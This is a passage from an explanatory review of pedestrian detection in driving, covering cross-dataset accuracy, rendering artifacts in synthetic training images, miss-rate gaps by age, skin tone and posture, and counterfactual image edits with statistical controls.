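A lower score on another dataset may only mean that the other dataset is harder. In Wang and colleagues' bird's-eye-view evaluation, PointRCNN trained on nuScenes, whose lidar has just 32 beams, scored higher on Lyft and Waymo than on nuScenes. The sensible comparison is with a detector trained on the target dataset. On Caltech, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 8.8% when trained on CityPersons and 6.2% when trained on Caltech, so it did lose accuracy from the change of dataset. The 8.8% was still lower than its miss rate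 on CityPersons.

When a detector performs worse on another dataset, the drop reflects both spurious cues and real differences between the datasets. KITTI shows clear weather in daytime, while BDD100k includes night, rain and snow. Even a detector that relied only on the pedestrian's body would find fewer people in the dark. Sensors also differ. Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many laser points per car in Waymo as in nuScenes. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) isolates the effect of the sensor by recording the same simulated traffic with two camera setups, so any drop in performance between them comes from the cameras.

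The effect of labelling is harder to isolate. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained Faster R-CNN on COCO, Objects365, Cityscapes and BDD100k and tested every pairing. Between the two driving datasets, AP was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other (the paper's text and table assign these figures to opposite directions). They then translated each predicted class name to the closest name in the target dataset, so that synonyms no longer counted as errors. AP rose by only 0.012 to 0.036, so class names explain little of the loss. But the translation left the boxes unchanged, and a detector that had learned to box visible parts would still fail against full-body labels. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) converts one dataset's annotations, including the boxes, to another's conventions before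 training, and reports gains of up to 4.8 points of AP over competing methods.

A small drop in accuracy between two datasets is weak evidence that a detector doesn't rely on dataset bias, because the datasets can share the same bias. CityPersons and Caltech both use bounding boxes with a fixed aspect ratio, so a detector that has learned the ratio benefits from it on both. Both also consist of street scenes filmed from a car. A detector that relied on seeing pavement behind a pedestrian could do well on both datasets and still miss a pedestrian on a motorway.

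## Do detectors trained on synthetic images rely on rendering artifacts?

Software that renders a street tracks which pixels belong to each pedestrian, so it can output exact labels with every image at almost no cost, and nobody has to draw boxes by hand. Developers can also render collisions and near-collisions, which Hagn (2024) notes in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* cannot be safely recorded on real roads. Synthetic images may be fully rendered, made by pasting objects into photographs, or produced by a generative model. All three methods leave artifacts that a camera would not, and a detector can learn these artifacts along with the pedestrians.

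### When an artifact marks the object

A pasted object often has an edge that is too sharp or, after smoothing, too soft, and its lighting may not match the scene. Renderers usually simulate an ideal camera, so their images lack sensor noise. A simulator with a small set of pedestrian models shows the same few coats thousands of times, and its surfaces repeat the same textures.

A detector can only use an artifact as a shortcut for finding pedestrians if the artifact is more common on pedestrians than elsewhere in the images. The paste edge and the repeated coat meet this condition. Missing noise meets it when a developer inserts a rendered pedestrian into a real photograph, where everything else is noisy, but not in a fully rendered scene, where the road lacks noise too.

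In a hypothetical training set, a developer pastes pedestrians into street photographs and blurs their outlines to hide the cut, and the pictures contain no other blurred edges. A blurred outline appears in 98% of the pedestrian boxes (the other pedestrians are too small for it to show) and in 1% of the other candidate boxes, which happen to catch part of a pedestrian. A real pedestrian has no such outline, and the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.02/0.99, or about 1/50. The distant figure from the first section, whose body alone gave a ratio of 10, therefore gets odds of 0.2 and a probability of 0.17, which is even lower than the 0.38 it got for standing on a motorway.

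If the developer had blurred the whole picture, lamp posts would be as blurred as people, and blur could not separate them. The detector might still do worse on sharp photographs because it never trained on any, but it would not be using a shortcut. Other changes to the training set help to different degrees:

| Training set | Likelihood ratio of a missing blurred outline | Probability for the real pedestrian |
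|---|---|---|
| Every pedestrian pasted and blurred | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Other objects also pasted and blurred, filling half of the other boxes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| One pedestrian in ten from a real photograph | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Half of the pedestrians left unblurred | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Pasting other objects into the training images mainly prevents false alarms, because a blurred outline then favours a pedestrian by only 2 to 1 instead of 98 to 1. It does little to help the detector find real pedestrians, who have no such outline. The detector finds them only if some of the pedestrians in its training images also lacked the outline.

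### Learning from paste edges

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, tested the effect of paste edges on a detector for kitchen products. They cut products out of photographs, pasted them onto random indoor backgrounds, and trained Faster R-CNN on the resulting images. They tested it on real photographs of kitchens containing eleven of the products.

| How the training objects were pasted | Mean AP on real photographs (%) |
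|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the edge | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| Mixture of blending methods | 72.4 |
| Mixture, with every scene repeated under each method | 73.7 |
| The same, plus other pasted objects as distractors | 76.2 |

Repeating a scene with each blending method produces copies that differ only in their blending. A feature that depends on one kind of edge changes between copies while the label stays the same, so training favours features that all the copies share.

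Poisson blending adjusts the object's colours to fit the background, which smooths the edge but can also damage the object. *DeePaste* (2021), which instead uses an inpainting network to fill in the area around a pasted object, notes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object. In Dwibedi and colleagues' test, AP for a packet of rice fell from 57.7% without blending to 20.7% with Poisson blending. The low score for Poisson blending is therefore weak evidence about how edges affect detection.

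The mixture is better evidence because it beat all the separate methods, even though it included the Poisson images. If damage to the objects were all that mattered, it should have scored somewhere between them. The result is what one would expect if variety stops the detector from relying on one kind of edge, but varied training images often help for other reasons. Researchers could test directly whether a detector responds to paste edges by adding such an edge around a patch of empty worktop and checking whether the detector reports a product there.

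Training on real photographs from the same collection of kitchens gave a mean AP of 86.3%, higher than training on even the best pasted set. Training on both gave 88.8%.

### Simulating the camera

Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, added real camera flaws to rendered street scenes. Their software blurred each image slightly, shifted the red and blue channels apart as a lens does, added random noise, and overexposed the brightest 2% of pixels. They measured noise and colour shift, each in about ten Cityscapes images, then tuned the settings automatically.

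A DeepLabV3+ segmentation network trained on the plain rendered images had an mIoU of 40.4% on Cityscapes, which rose to 47.6% with the simulated camera. Randomly chosen camera settings also helped, though less than measured ones, so part of the gain came from adding imperfections of any kind.

To measure the remaining gap, Hagn and Grau calculated the IoU on every test image for two networks, one trained on synthetic images and one trained on Cityscapes. They sorted both lists of scores and compared them rank by rank. The average difference, known as the earth mover's distance, fell from 32.7 to 26.5 points (27.5 in the abstract), so camera flaws accounted for about a fifth of the gap.

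These flaws affected the whole image, so the original network could not have used missing noise to tell a pedestrian from the road. The gain probably came from making the training images more like the test images. But noise also hides fine detail, so it may have kept the network from learning the repeated textures of particular rendered objects, which would be a shortcut. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Carlson et al. (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, had already found that similar camera effects reduced the gap for detectors in urban driving scenes.

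### Randomising the scene

Domain randomisation gives up realism. Developers vary textures, lighting, poses and backgrounds so widely that no particular rendered surface accompanies an object. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) reports that a detector trained on such images and then fine-tuned on real ones did better than detectors that started from more photorealistic datasets, and better than a detector trained on real images alone. Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Scene-Specific Car Detection and Pose Estimation*, randomised the appearance of cars for cameras that watch one fixed scene. This worked better than fine-tuning an existing model on a small number of real images.

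Placing cars at random also destroys useful context, such as cars being on roads. *Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018) therefore kept a plausible street layout and randomised within it. A detector trained only on these synthetic images found cars in KITTI better than one trained with fully random placement and one trained on real images from BDD100k. Rendering artifacts therefore did less harm here than the differences between two real driving datasets. This result is for cars, which are rigid and easier to model than people.

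The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several studies that making synthetic images more varied often helps more than making them more realistic. This is consistent with detectors learning artifacts, because variety breaks the link between an artifact and an object. An equally consistent and simpler explanation is that varied images are more likely to include something like the real scene.

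### Texture bias in near-infrared images

*Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) measured whether training on synthetic images makes networks depend on texture. Near-infrared cameras work by day and night, but labelled images from them are scarce. The researchers trained three segmentation networks on real or synthetic images and tested them on real near-infrared images. One set of tests covered car interiors. The other covered streets, with synthetic images from the computer game GTA5 and real ones from Seoul.

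The researchers also used a diffusion model, fine-tuned on a few dozen real infrared images, to make the synthetic images look like infrared photographs. They then divided the images into Voronoi cells and repainted some cells in the styles of paintings. In the table, shape bias is the cue-decomposition score described earlier, and "repainted" images are those with the infrared look that were divided into four cells, each with a 75% chance of being repainted.

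| Scene and network | Shape bias, real training | Shape bias, synthetic | Shape bias, repainted | mIoU, real training | mIoU, synthetic | mIoU, best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior, DeepLabV3+ | 0.620 | 0.296 | 0.583 | 75.1 | 32.0 | 44.3 |
| Interior, SegFormer | 0.489 | 0.394 | 0.595 | 81.7 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Interior, Mask2Former | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.553 | 82.9 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
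| Street, DeepLabV3+ | 0.371 | 0.430 | 0.477 | 67.0 | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| Street, SegFormer | 0.431 | 0.301 | 0.577 | 62.6 | 28.1 | 43.7 |
| Street, Mask2Former | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.529 | 73.5 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

In car interiors, training on synthetic images instead of real ones lowered the shape bias of all three networks, though barely for Mask2Former. On streets, it lowered only SegFormer's. The other two networks' shape bias rose, but mainly because they did very badly on shuffled images; the colour textures they had learned from the game were of little use in infrared. Repainting cells raised shape bias in every case except Mask2Former on streets, where repainting the whole image in one style raised it to 0.684 instead.

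Texture bias does not explain all of the accuracy loss. Mask2Former's shape bias in car interiors was almost the same whether it was trained on real or synthetic images, but its mIoU differed by 26 points.

Stillger and colleagues call the infrared look the main source of improvement and the repainting a supplement. This is true for DeepLabV3+ on streets, where the infrared look alone raised mIoU from 21.6 to 45.0. Much of that gain may come from turning colour images into infrared ones, which has little to do with rendering artifacts. In car interiors, the infrared look alone raised mIoU only from 32.0 to 35.2, and repainting added more. On streets, Mask2Former performed worse with four of the five alterations in the main comparison than with the unaltered synthetic images.

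The street results are also less encouraging for pedestrian detection than the averages suggest. The largest gains were for vegetation, sky and road, while people were one of two classes that did not show the general improvement.

### Worse on real images, but why?

Hofmeijer and colleagues treat it as well established that detectors trained only on synthetic images do worse on real ones, though there are exceptions like the KITTI result. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found the same drop for traffic detection with a simulated event camera, a less common sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full frames.

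The second claim, that rendering artifacts cause the drop, has much weaker evidence. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest it only as a possible reason why adding a few real images to a synthetic training set helps so much. The worked example shows how this could happen: taking one pedestrian in ten from a real photograph raised the probability from 0.17 to 0.54. But real images also add real streets, clothes and viewpoints. When Dwibedi and colleagues tested on a second set of indoor scenes, adding a tenth of the real kitchen images to the pasted ones raised mean AP from 36.5% to 43.2%. Those real images lacked paste edges, but they also showed the products where people normally put them.

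Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers. If artifacts such as noise and edges were the main problem, one might expect the early layers to differ, since they respond to fine detail. But the later layers determine how much weight each early feature gets, so a detector could rely on paste edges without any change in its early layers.

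Rendered and real datasets usually differ in much more than artifacts. Hagn's dissertation considers several possible influences on the gap, including the number of training images, the number of distinct pedestrian models and where each class appears in the image. Only the reuse of pedestrian models is an artifact in the sense used here. *Mind the domain gap* (2025) removes differences in location by comparing real laser scans of a place with simulated scans of the same place. Researchers could isolate the shortcut by training one detector on scenes where only the pedestrians carry an artifact and another on the same scenes with the artifact everywhere. If the first did worse on real pedestrians, the cause would be the link between the artifact and pedestrians.

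Diffusion models make this comparison more important because they can insert objects without a visible edge. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a study in which inserting vehicles of rare types into drone images improved vehicle detection. In these images, the inserted vehicle may be the only part that came from the generator, so any trace the generator leaves, even one people cannot see, would distinguish the vehicle from the background. Developers could guard against this by having the same model regenerate patches of empty road and by keeping enough real vehicles in the training set.

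## Why are some pedestrians missed more often than others?

In training sets made from driving footage, the typical pedestrian is usually an upright adult. A detector that relied on adult proportions would miss children, and those proportions would be a spurious feature because pedestrians can be any age. But a detector might also miss children because they are small, as detectors miss small people of every age. Both explanations predict a higher miss rate for children, so we can't tell from that alone which is right.

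### Children and adults

Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that 82% of the tested methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the best 24. Most methods also missed women more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant. The age gap averaged "0.04 percentage points", and reached 0.07 for methods trained on the older INRIA and Caltech datasets. These figures are almost certainly proportions, meaning gaps of 4 and 7 percentage points. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, summarise the result as children being missed 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. If the gap were only 0.04 percentage points, that ratio would mean the detectors missed only about one adult in a thousand.

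Brandao's methods mostly predate today's neural networks. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, tested eight neural detectors, four built for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, BDD100k, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators labelled age and gender for people at least 50 pixels high with little or no occlusion, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults on average. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the sampling error on the children's miss rate is about 2 points.

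The averages combine very different detectors. PRNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 61% of children and 44% of adults, while Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer of both, 27% and 5%. The gaps between children and adults are similar in percentage points, but PRNet was 1.4 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, and Cascade R-CNN was more than five times as likely.

### The same gap without any reliance on age

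Suppose a detector misses 50% of people with small boxes and 10% of people with large ones, whatever their age. Three quarters of the children in the test have small boxes, compared with one quarter of the adults.

| | Missed if small | Missed if large | Share with small boxes | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 10% | 75% | 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% |
| Adults | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% |

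The gap is 20 points, about as large as the one Li and colleagues measured, even though age has no effect on this detector. Size is a confounder because it is correlated with age and also affects detection.

To remove its effect, researchers can compare children and adults within each size class and average the differences, using the same mix of sizes for both groups:

matched gap = Σ w(s) × [ m_child(s) − m_adult(s) ]

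Here m(s) is a group's miss rate in size class s, and w(s) is the share of that class in the common mix. In the example, both differences are zero, so the matched gap is zero. If the detector also missed children 6 points more often in each size class, the raw gap would be 26 points and the matched gap 6.

A 20-point gap is a safety problem whatever its cause, because children are just as small on real roads as in the test. The gap is evidence of a shortcut only if it remains among pedestrians of similar size, occlusion, contrast and lighting. Even then, some other difference between the groups could be the cause.

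Li and colleagues suspect that size explains the age gap they found. Children tended to have small boxes, as did the people whom all the detectors missed. This fits the example above, but they did not compare children with adults of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to size.

They did check whether the unequal numbers of children and adults affected the result. They kept all the children, drew random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and found nearly the same detection gap between children and adults each time. This was expected, because discarding adults at random does not change how hard the remaining ones are to detect. The check does not test whether the detectors saw too few children in training.

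Confounding can also hide part of a gap. In the revised study, the age gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 points at night, but only 20.1 points overall. The overall gap can be smaller than both because the detectors missed more people of every age at night, and the night part of EuroCity Persons contained 21% of the labelled adults but only 12% of the children.

The gender gap varied with lighting too. Overall, the detectors missed women only 1.2 percentage points more often than men, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Differences in clothing or distance could produce this gap, and the study did not match pedestrians on either.

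The age gap in miss rates was between 18 and 21 percentage points at all three levels of image contrast, and was about the same in rain as in dry weather. The rain result is weak because the miss rates for children are all multiples of 5% or averages of such multiples, which suggests that the rainy images included only about 20 children. Contrast across a whole image is also a poor guide to how clearly a child stands out from the background.

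### What to match on

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined 21 properties of images and pedestrians that might affect whether a pedestrian is detected. They tested six networks on a synthetic dataset and five of them on CityPersons, included only pedestrians within 50 m, and plotted recall against each property. They called a property performance-limiting if recall changed with it in a way that did not simply follow how common each value was in the training data.

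Nine properties met this test: occlusion, distance, box height, crowding, fog, road wetness and three measures of edge strength. Occlusion had the strongest effect. One of the edge measures, boundary edge strength, is the average sharpness of brightness changes in a narrow band around the person's outline. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building, even if the rest of the picture has high contrast.

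Overall brightness and contrast were not among the nine, but this does not justify leaving lighting out of a comparison. The study could not measure what happens at night, because CityPersons contains only daytime images and the synthetic set's lighting categories run from full day to low sun.

Bayzidi and colleagues chose the nine properties partly by inspecting the graphs, and they examined one property at a time. Distance and box height largely measure the same thing, and people in crowds are often partly hidden. The list therefore helps in choosing which properties to match on, but it does not separate their effects.

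Matching pedestrians on size also tests something different from matching them on distance. With the camera from the earlier examples, an adult appears less than 50 pixels tall beyond about 24 m, while a child 1.1 m tall does so beyond about 16 m. Comparing the two at equal pixel height is the right way to test whether the detector treats children differently, but it pairs each child with an adult who is about 1.5 times as far away.

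A car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult, so a safety comparison should measure how often each is missed at the same distance. Li and colleagues excluded pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, which leaves out children at distances where adults are still included. At equal distances, the gap between children and adults would probably be larger than the one they reported.

### Skin tone: worse boxes or more misses?

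In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared detection of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, which was recorded in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight, and counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker.

The researchers found that even the same annotator labelled small images inconsistently, so they used only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (about 156 pixels high at the usual pedestrian proportions). Their test set contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

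| Average precision (%) | Lighter, IoU 0.5 | Darker, IoU 0.5 | Lighter, IoU 0.75 | Darker, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on COCO | 92.0 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| The same models, hidden people removed | 94.9 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K | 90.2 | 89.9 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| The same detector by day | 91.8 | 91.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| The same detector at night | 81.4 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 53.2 |

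The detectors did about equally well on both groups at the looser overlap requirement. The 11-point gap appeared only when a box had to fit tightly, so the models mostly found darker-skinned people but drew worse boxes around them. A badly fitting box is still a detection, but it can cause errors, for instance in estimating distance, because the position formula uses the box's lower edge.

Excluding partly hidden people from the comparison did not reduce the gap, which also persisted in daylight. The gap reversed at night, but that comparison included only 15 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither occlusion nor time of day explains the overall gap.

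The sample may be too small to establish that the gap exists. The researchers calculate that average precision measured on 100 people is accurate only to within 17 points. Confirming a true difference of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the gap appears in many models and in the larger training set, but testing more models on the same 100 people does not reduce the sampling error.

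Labelling rules could also contribute. Wilson and colleagues note that BDD100K's boxes for people often include umbrellas and suitcases, while COCO's generally do not. A model trained on COCO would draw too small a box around anyone carrying a suitcase. If one group in the sample carried such things more often, its boxes would fit worse for a reason unrelated to skin tone. For the same Faster R-CNN design, the gap at IoU 0.75 was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. This is consistent with the explanation, but the difference could also be noise.

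### A reported skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of Li and colleagues' study also reported that the eight detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites the study under a title that emphasizes this result, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*.

The figure spread quickly. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported it and blamed training images that show more light-skinned people. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Driverless car, less attentive to minority groups* repeated it. *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed the press reports as showing a credible risk of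 harm.

In the revised version, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rates were 29.7% for darker-skinned and 30.2% for lighter-skinned people. Three of the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often.

The gap in the first version came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.78% of the darker-skinned people (306 of 789) but only about a tenth of the lighter-skinned ones. The gap averaged 0.2 points among the other six detectors. At night, when the first version reported a wider gap, these six had a miss rate 2 points higher for lighter-skinned people. In the revised results, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed no more than 5.3% of darker-skinned people at any level of contrast.

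Two detectors of different designs missed exactly the same number of people, which suggests that the first version contained a processing error. The press release's explanation, that the training data had too few dark-skinned people, was for a gap that the revision removed.

The revised result agrees with that of Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no difference at the same overlap requirement, IoU 0.5. The two results are not fully independent, however, because Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from existing annotations of BDD100K, and the counts, 2,724 and 789, match those in Wilson and colleagues' training set. Both studies depend on large, clearly visible people from one American dataset, so they cannot rule out a difference for distant pedestrians, whose skin annotators cannot classify reliably.

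### Posture and direction

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture by testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. All the pedestrians were over 60 pixels high and had 17 annotated joints. From the joint positions, the researchers calculated whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent by at least 90 degrees. The annotations also gave the direction each person faced. To check whether box height could explain what they found, they repeated the comparison on people with boxes over 110 pixels high, about half of the total.

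| More often missed | Compared with | Gap, all pedestrians (points) | Gap, over 110 pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 7.7 |

These are averages over the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The last column is calculated from the published differences between the two sets, which are interpreted here as changes in the size of each gap because the three figures for direction are consistent only on that interpretation.

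None of the gaps shrinks much among large pedestrians, so small boxes do not explain them. However, height is only part of size, because a person seen from the side with legs together covers fewer pixels than a person of the same height who faces the camera or takes a long stride. The comparison also did not control for occlusion. A detector may miss people whose legs are together because it relies on spread legs as a cue, or simply because fewer pixels of the person are visible.

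With this many pedestrians, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's h. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

The measure averaged 0.16 for leg position and 0.12 for elbows. Li and colleagues' average miss rates for children and adults give 0.43, so the age gap is much larger, although that comparison lacks the check on size. The gap for side views is also modest, but many of the people a driver sees from the side are crossing the road.

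Hiding parts of the body had larger effects. Detectors missed people 21.1 points more often when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 points for the head. A parked car that covers someone's ankles usually covers much of the rest of the body too, whereas an eye also counts as hidden when the person is just facing away. The differences therefore don't establish that detectors rely mainly on legs.

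### Clothing and wheelchairs

Clothing affects detection partly by changing how clearly a person's outline shows against the background. A dark coat blends into a dark building but stands out against snow, so comparing people in dark and bright clothes without recording the background would mix the effects of clothing and background. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar boundary edge strength. If a detector still missed people in unusual clothing more often, that would suggest it relies on familiar textures, as with the patterned dress discussed earlier.

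Li and colleagues did not include disability because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a vehicle. The rules for drawing boxes could also distort the result for wheelchair users. Suppose a person in a wheelchair, seen from the side, is 100 pixels high and 90 wide. A detector that has learned the fixed width-to-height ratio of 0.41 for pedestrians would draw a box 41 pixels wide. Even if that box lay entirely on the person, its IoU would be 0.46, and the benchmark would count the person as missed. A fair test would report separately how often the detector produced no box at all.

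### Would more balanced training data help?

Rarity is a poor guide to which people detectors miss, so adding more training examples of a frequently missed group may not help. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, people with straight elbows were three times as common as people with a bent one, yet detectors missed them more often. Detectors missed people seen from behind least often, although that was the rarest of the three viewing directions. These frequencies come from the test images, but street scenes used for training probably have a similar mix.

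A detector learns by reducing its total error over the training examples, so a group with 3.5 times as many members has up to 3.5 times as much influence on what it learns. Wilson and colleagues tested a way to rebalance this influence without new images. They retrained Faster R-CNN, multiplying the error on each darker-skinned person in the classification and box-fitting stage by a fixed weight.

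With a weight of 3, average precision at IoU 0.75 rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and with a weight of 10 it was 5.8. Both groups may have improved mainly because the extra weight made training focus on large, clearly visible people, the only ones with skin-tone labels. Weighting a random selection of equally large people would test this.

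More training on pedestrians can also narrow some detection gaps while widening others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues fine-tuned a small YOLOv12 detector on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, this reduced the gap for leg position from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the gap for elbows from 7.7 to 4.3, but increased the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

Li and colleagues propose brightening images before detection to reduce detection gaps at night. They base this on the smaller gaps they found by day, but day and night differ in more than brightness, and brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise.

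The remedy for missed children depends on why detectors miss them. Brandao suggests that detectors may have overfitted to the appearance of adults, since children are a minority of the population and often in school when developers record street scenes. Children also run, play and bend down more than adults. If detectors rely on adult proportions and postures, more images of children should reduce the gap even among people of equal pixel height. If they miss children because children look smaller in the image, more images of small pedestrians of any age, or a higher-resolution camera, should help as much as more images of children. Simulated scenes that change only the pedestrian's age could separate these explanations without any matching.

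## How can edited scenes show that a detector relies on a cue?

Testers can edit one property of an image, such as the background behind a pedestrian, and check whether the detector still finds the person. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. It keeps the rest of the scene the same, whereas matching children and adults by size still compares different people in different scenes, which may differ in ways nobody recorded.

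### An edit and its control

The tester names a suspected cue, such as pavement behind pedestrians, and collects images that contain the cue and a clearly visible pedestrian. An editing tool replaces the pavement with motorway asphalt and leaves the pedestrian unchanged. The tester runs the detector on both versions with the same settings, then counts the pedestrians the detector found only in the original (lost detections) and only in the edited version (gained detections).

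Some of these changes will have nothing to do with pavement, because redrawing part of an image alters its fine detail, which can easily turn a confidence of 0.51 into 0.49. The tester therefore repeats the test with a control edit, which redraws the same area with the same tool but keeps the cue. Here, the control replaces the pavement with a different pavement, which should be about as dark as the asphalt so that the pedestrian stands out equally well against both.

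The images must include pedestrians the detector missed before the edit. If testers use only pedestrians it found, they can count new misses but never new detections, and even a harmless edit will seem to cause misses.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a tester makes both edits to images of 1,000 pedestrians:

| Edit | Lost | Gained | Net loss | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement replaced with motorway | 80 | 20 | 60 (6 points) | 36 |
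| Pavement replaced with other pavement | 30 | 20 | 10 (1 point) | 2 |

The control suggests that redrawing alone costs about 1 point, which leaves about 5 points for the missing pavement.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a net loss. It uses only the pairs in which the result changed, because an edit with no systematic effect should produce about as many gains as losses. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

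χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The motorway edit gives 60²/100 = 36, and chance would produce a value at least that large about twice in a billion tests. The control gives 10²/50 = 2, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 16% of the time.

These two results do not show that the edits differ from each other, so the tester also has to compare the two edited versions of each image. The detector finds 50 more pedestrians on the new pavement than on the motorway. If the two edits affected as many of the same pedestrians as possible, there would be 50 changes, all in one direction, and the statistic would be 50. If they affected entirely different pedestrians, 100 changes would go in one direction and 50 in the other, and the statistic would be 16.7. The difference is significant in both cases.

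The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so 1,000 pedestrians from ten video clips would be much weaker evidence. An average drop of 5 points can also hide a large effect on a small group. If the whole difference came from 200 distant pedestrians, the missing pavement would cause a 25-point drop among them.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Main advantage | Main problem | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
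| Cut and paste | Keeps the object's real pixels | Seams and mismatched lighting | Paste onto a background of the same kind |
| Inpainting | Keeps everything outside the filled area | The tool may fill the area unnaturally | Fill an equally large area that does not contain the cue |
| Generative editing | Can change almost anything on request | May change other things too | Redraw without asking for a change |
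| Re-rendering in a simulator | Changes exactly the chosen setting | The whole image is synthetic | Change a similar setting that should not matter |

Object transplants use cut and paste, and *ContextShift* effectively included a control by pasting objects onto familiar as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Testers who use inpainting can also check whether the result depends on the tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from pictures with a diffusion model, then repeated the edits with an older type of inpainting network. Its main findings, which concern how people and models describe scenes, held with both tools.

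Generative editors follow written instructions. *SparseWAM* (2026), which tests driving models rather than detectors, used one to remove the vehicle ahead from 400 images and insert a pedestrian into 400 others. Such edits can fail without warning, for example by leaving part of the vehicle visible or changing the road layout. Human reviewers rejected 1.82% of the edits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) limits the instructions to at most one change per scene, from a fixed list that includes adding a pedestrian and removing a stop sign. The editor may still make changes that weren't in the instructions.

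Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, use the term "edits leakage" for side effects such as the slight changes that recolouring an object can make to the details around it. To limit this, they confined the edit to the object's outline and restored the original content outside it. They also ran a control that redrew each image without changing any attribute.

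Thirteen segmentation models averaged an mIoU of 84.4 on the original everyday photographs, 83.2 after plain redrawing, 80.5 after a colour change and 60.0 after a change of material, such as to wood or metal. Plain redrawing, the control, accounts for 1.2 points of the roughly 4-point drop after the colour change, but for very little of the 24-point drop after the material change. Each edited object filled more than a fifth of the picture, so these results are weak evidence about distant road users.

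Yin and colleagues also removed badly drawn regions from the test automatically. They ran a segmentation model on the edited images and excluded pixels where its error was more than twice, or less than half, the usual error for that class. This filter can also remove real failures, since a model that relies on colour should make large errors on a recoloured object. It may therefore make models look more robust than they are.

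Another way to reduce artifacts is to process the image again after editing. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which edits images to train vehicle detectors, tries blurring the edited images or running a second generative model over them so that edited and unedited areas look more alike. A test that compares a detector's results on the original and edited images would need to process both the same way, or the processing would be another difference between them.

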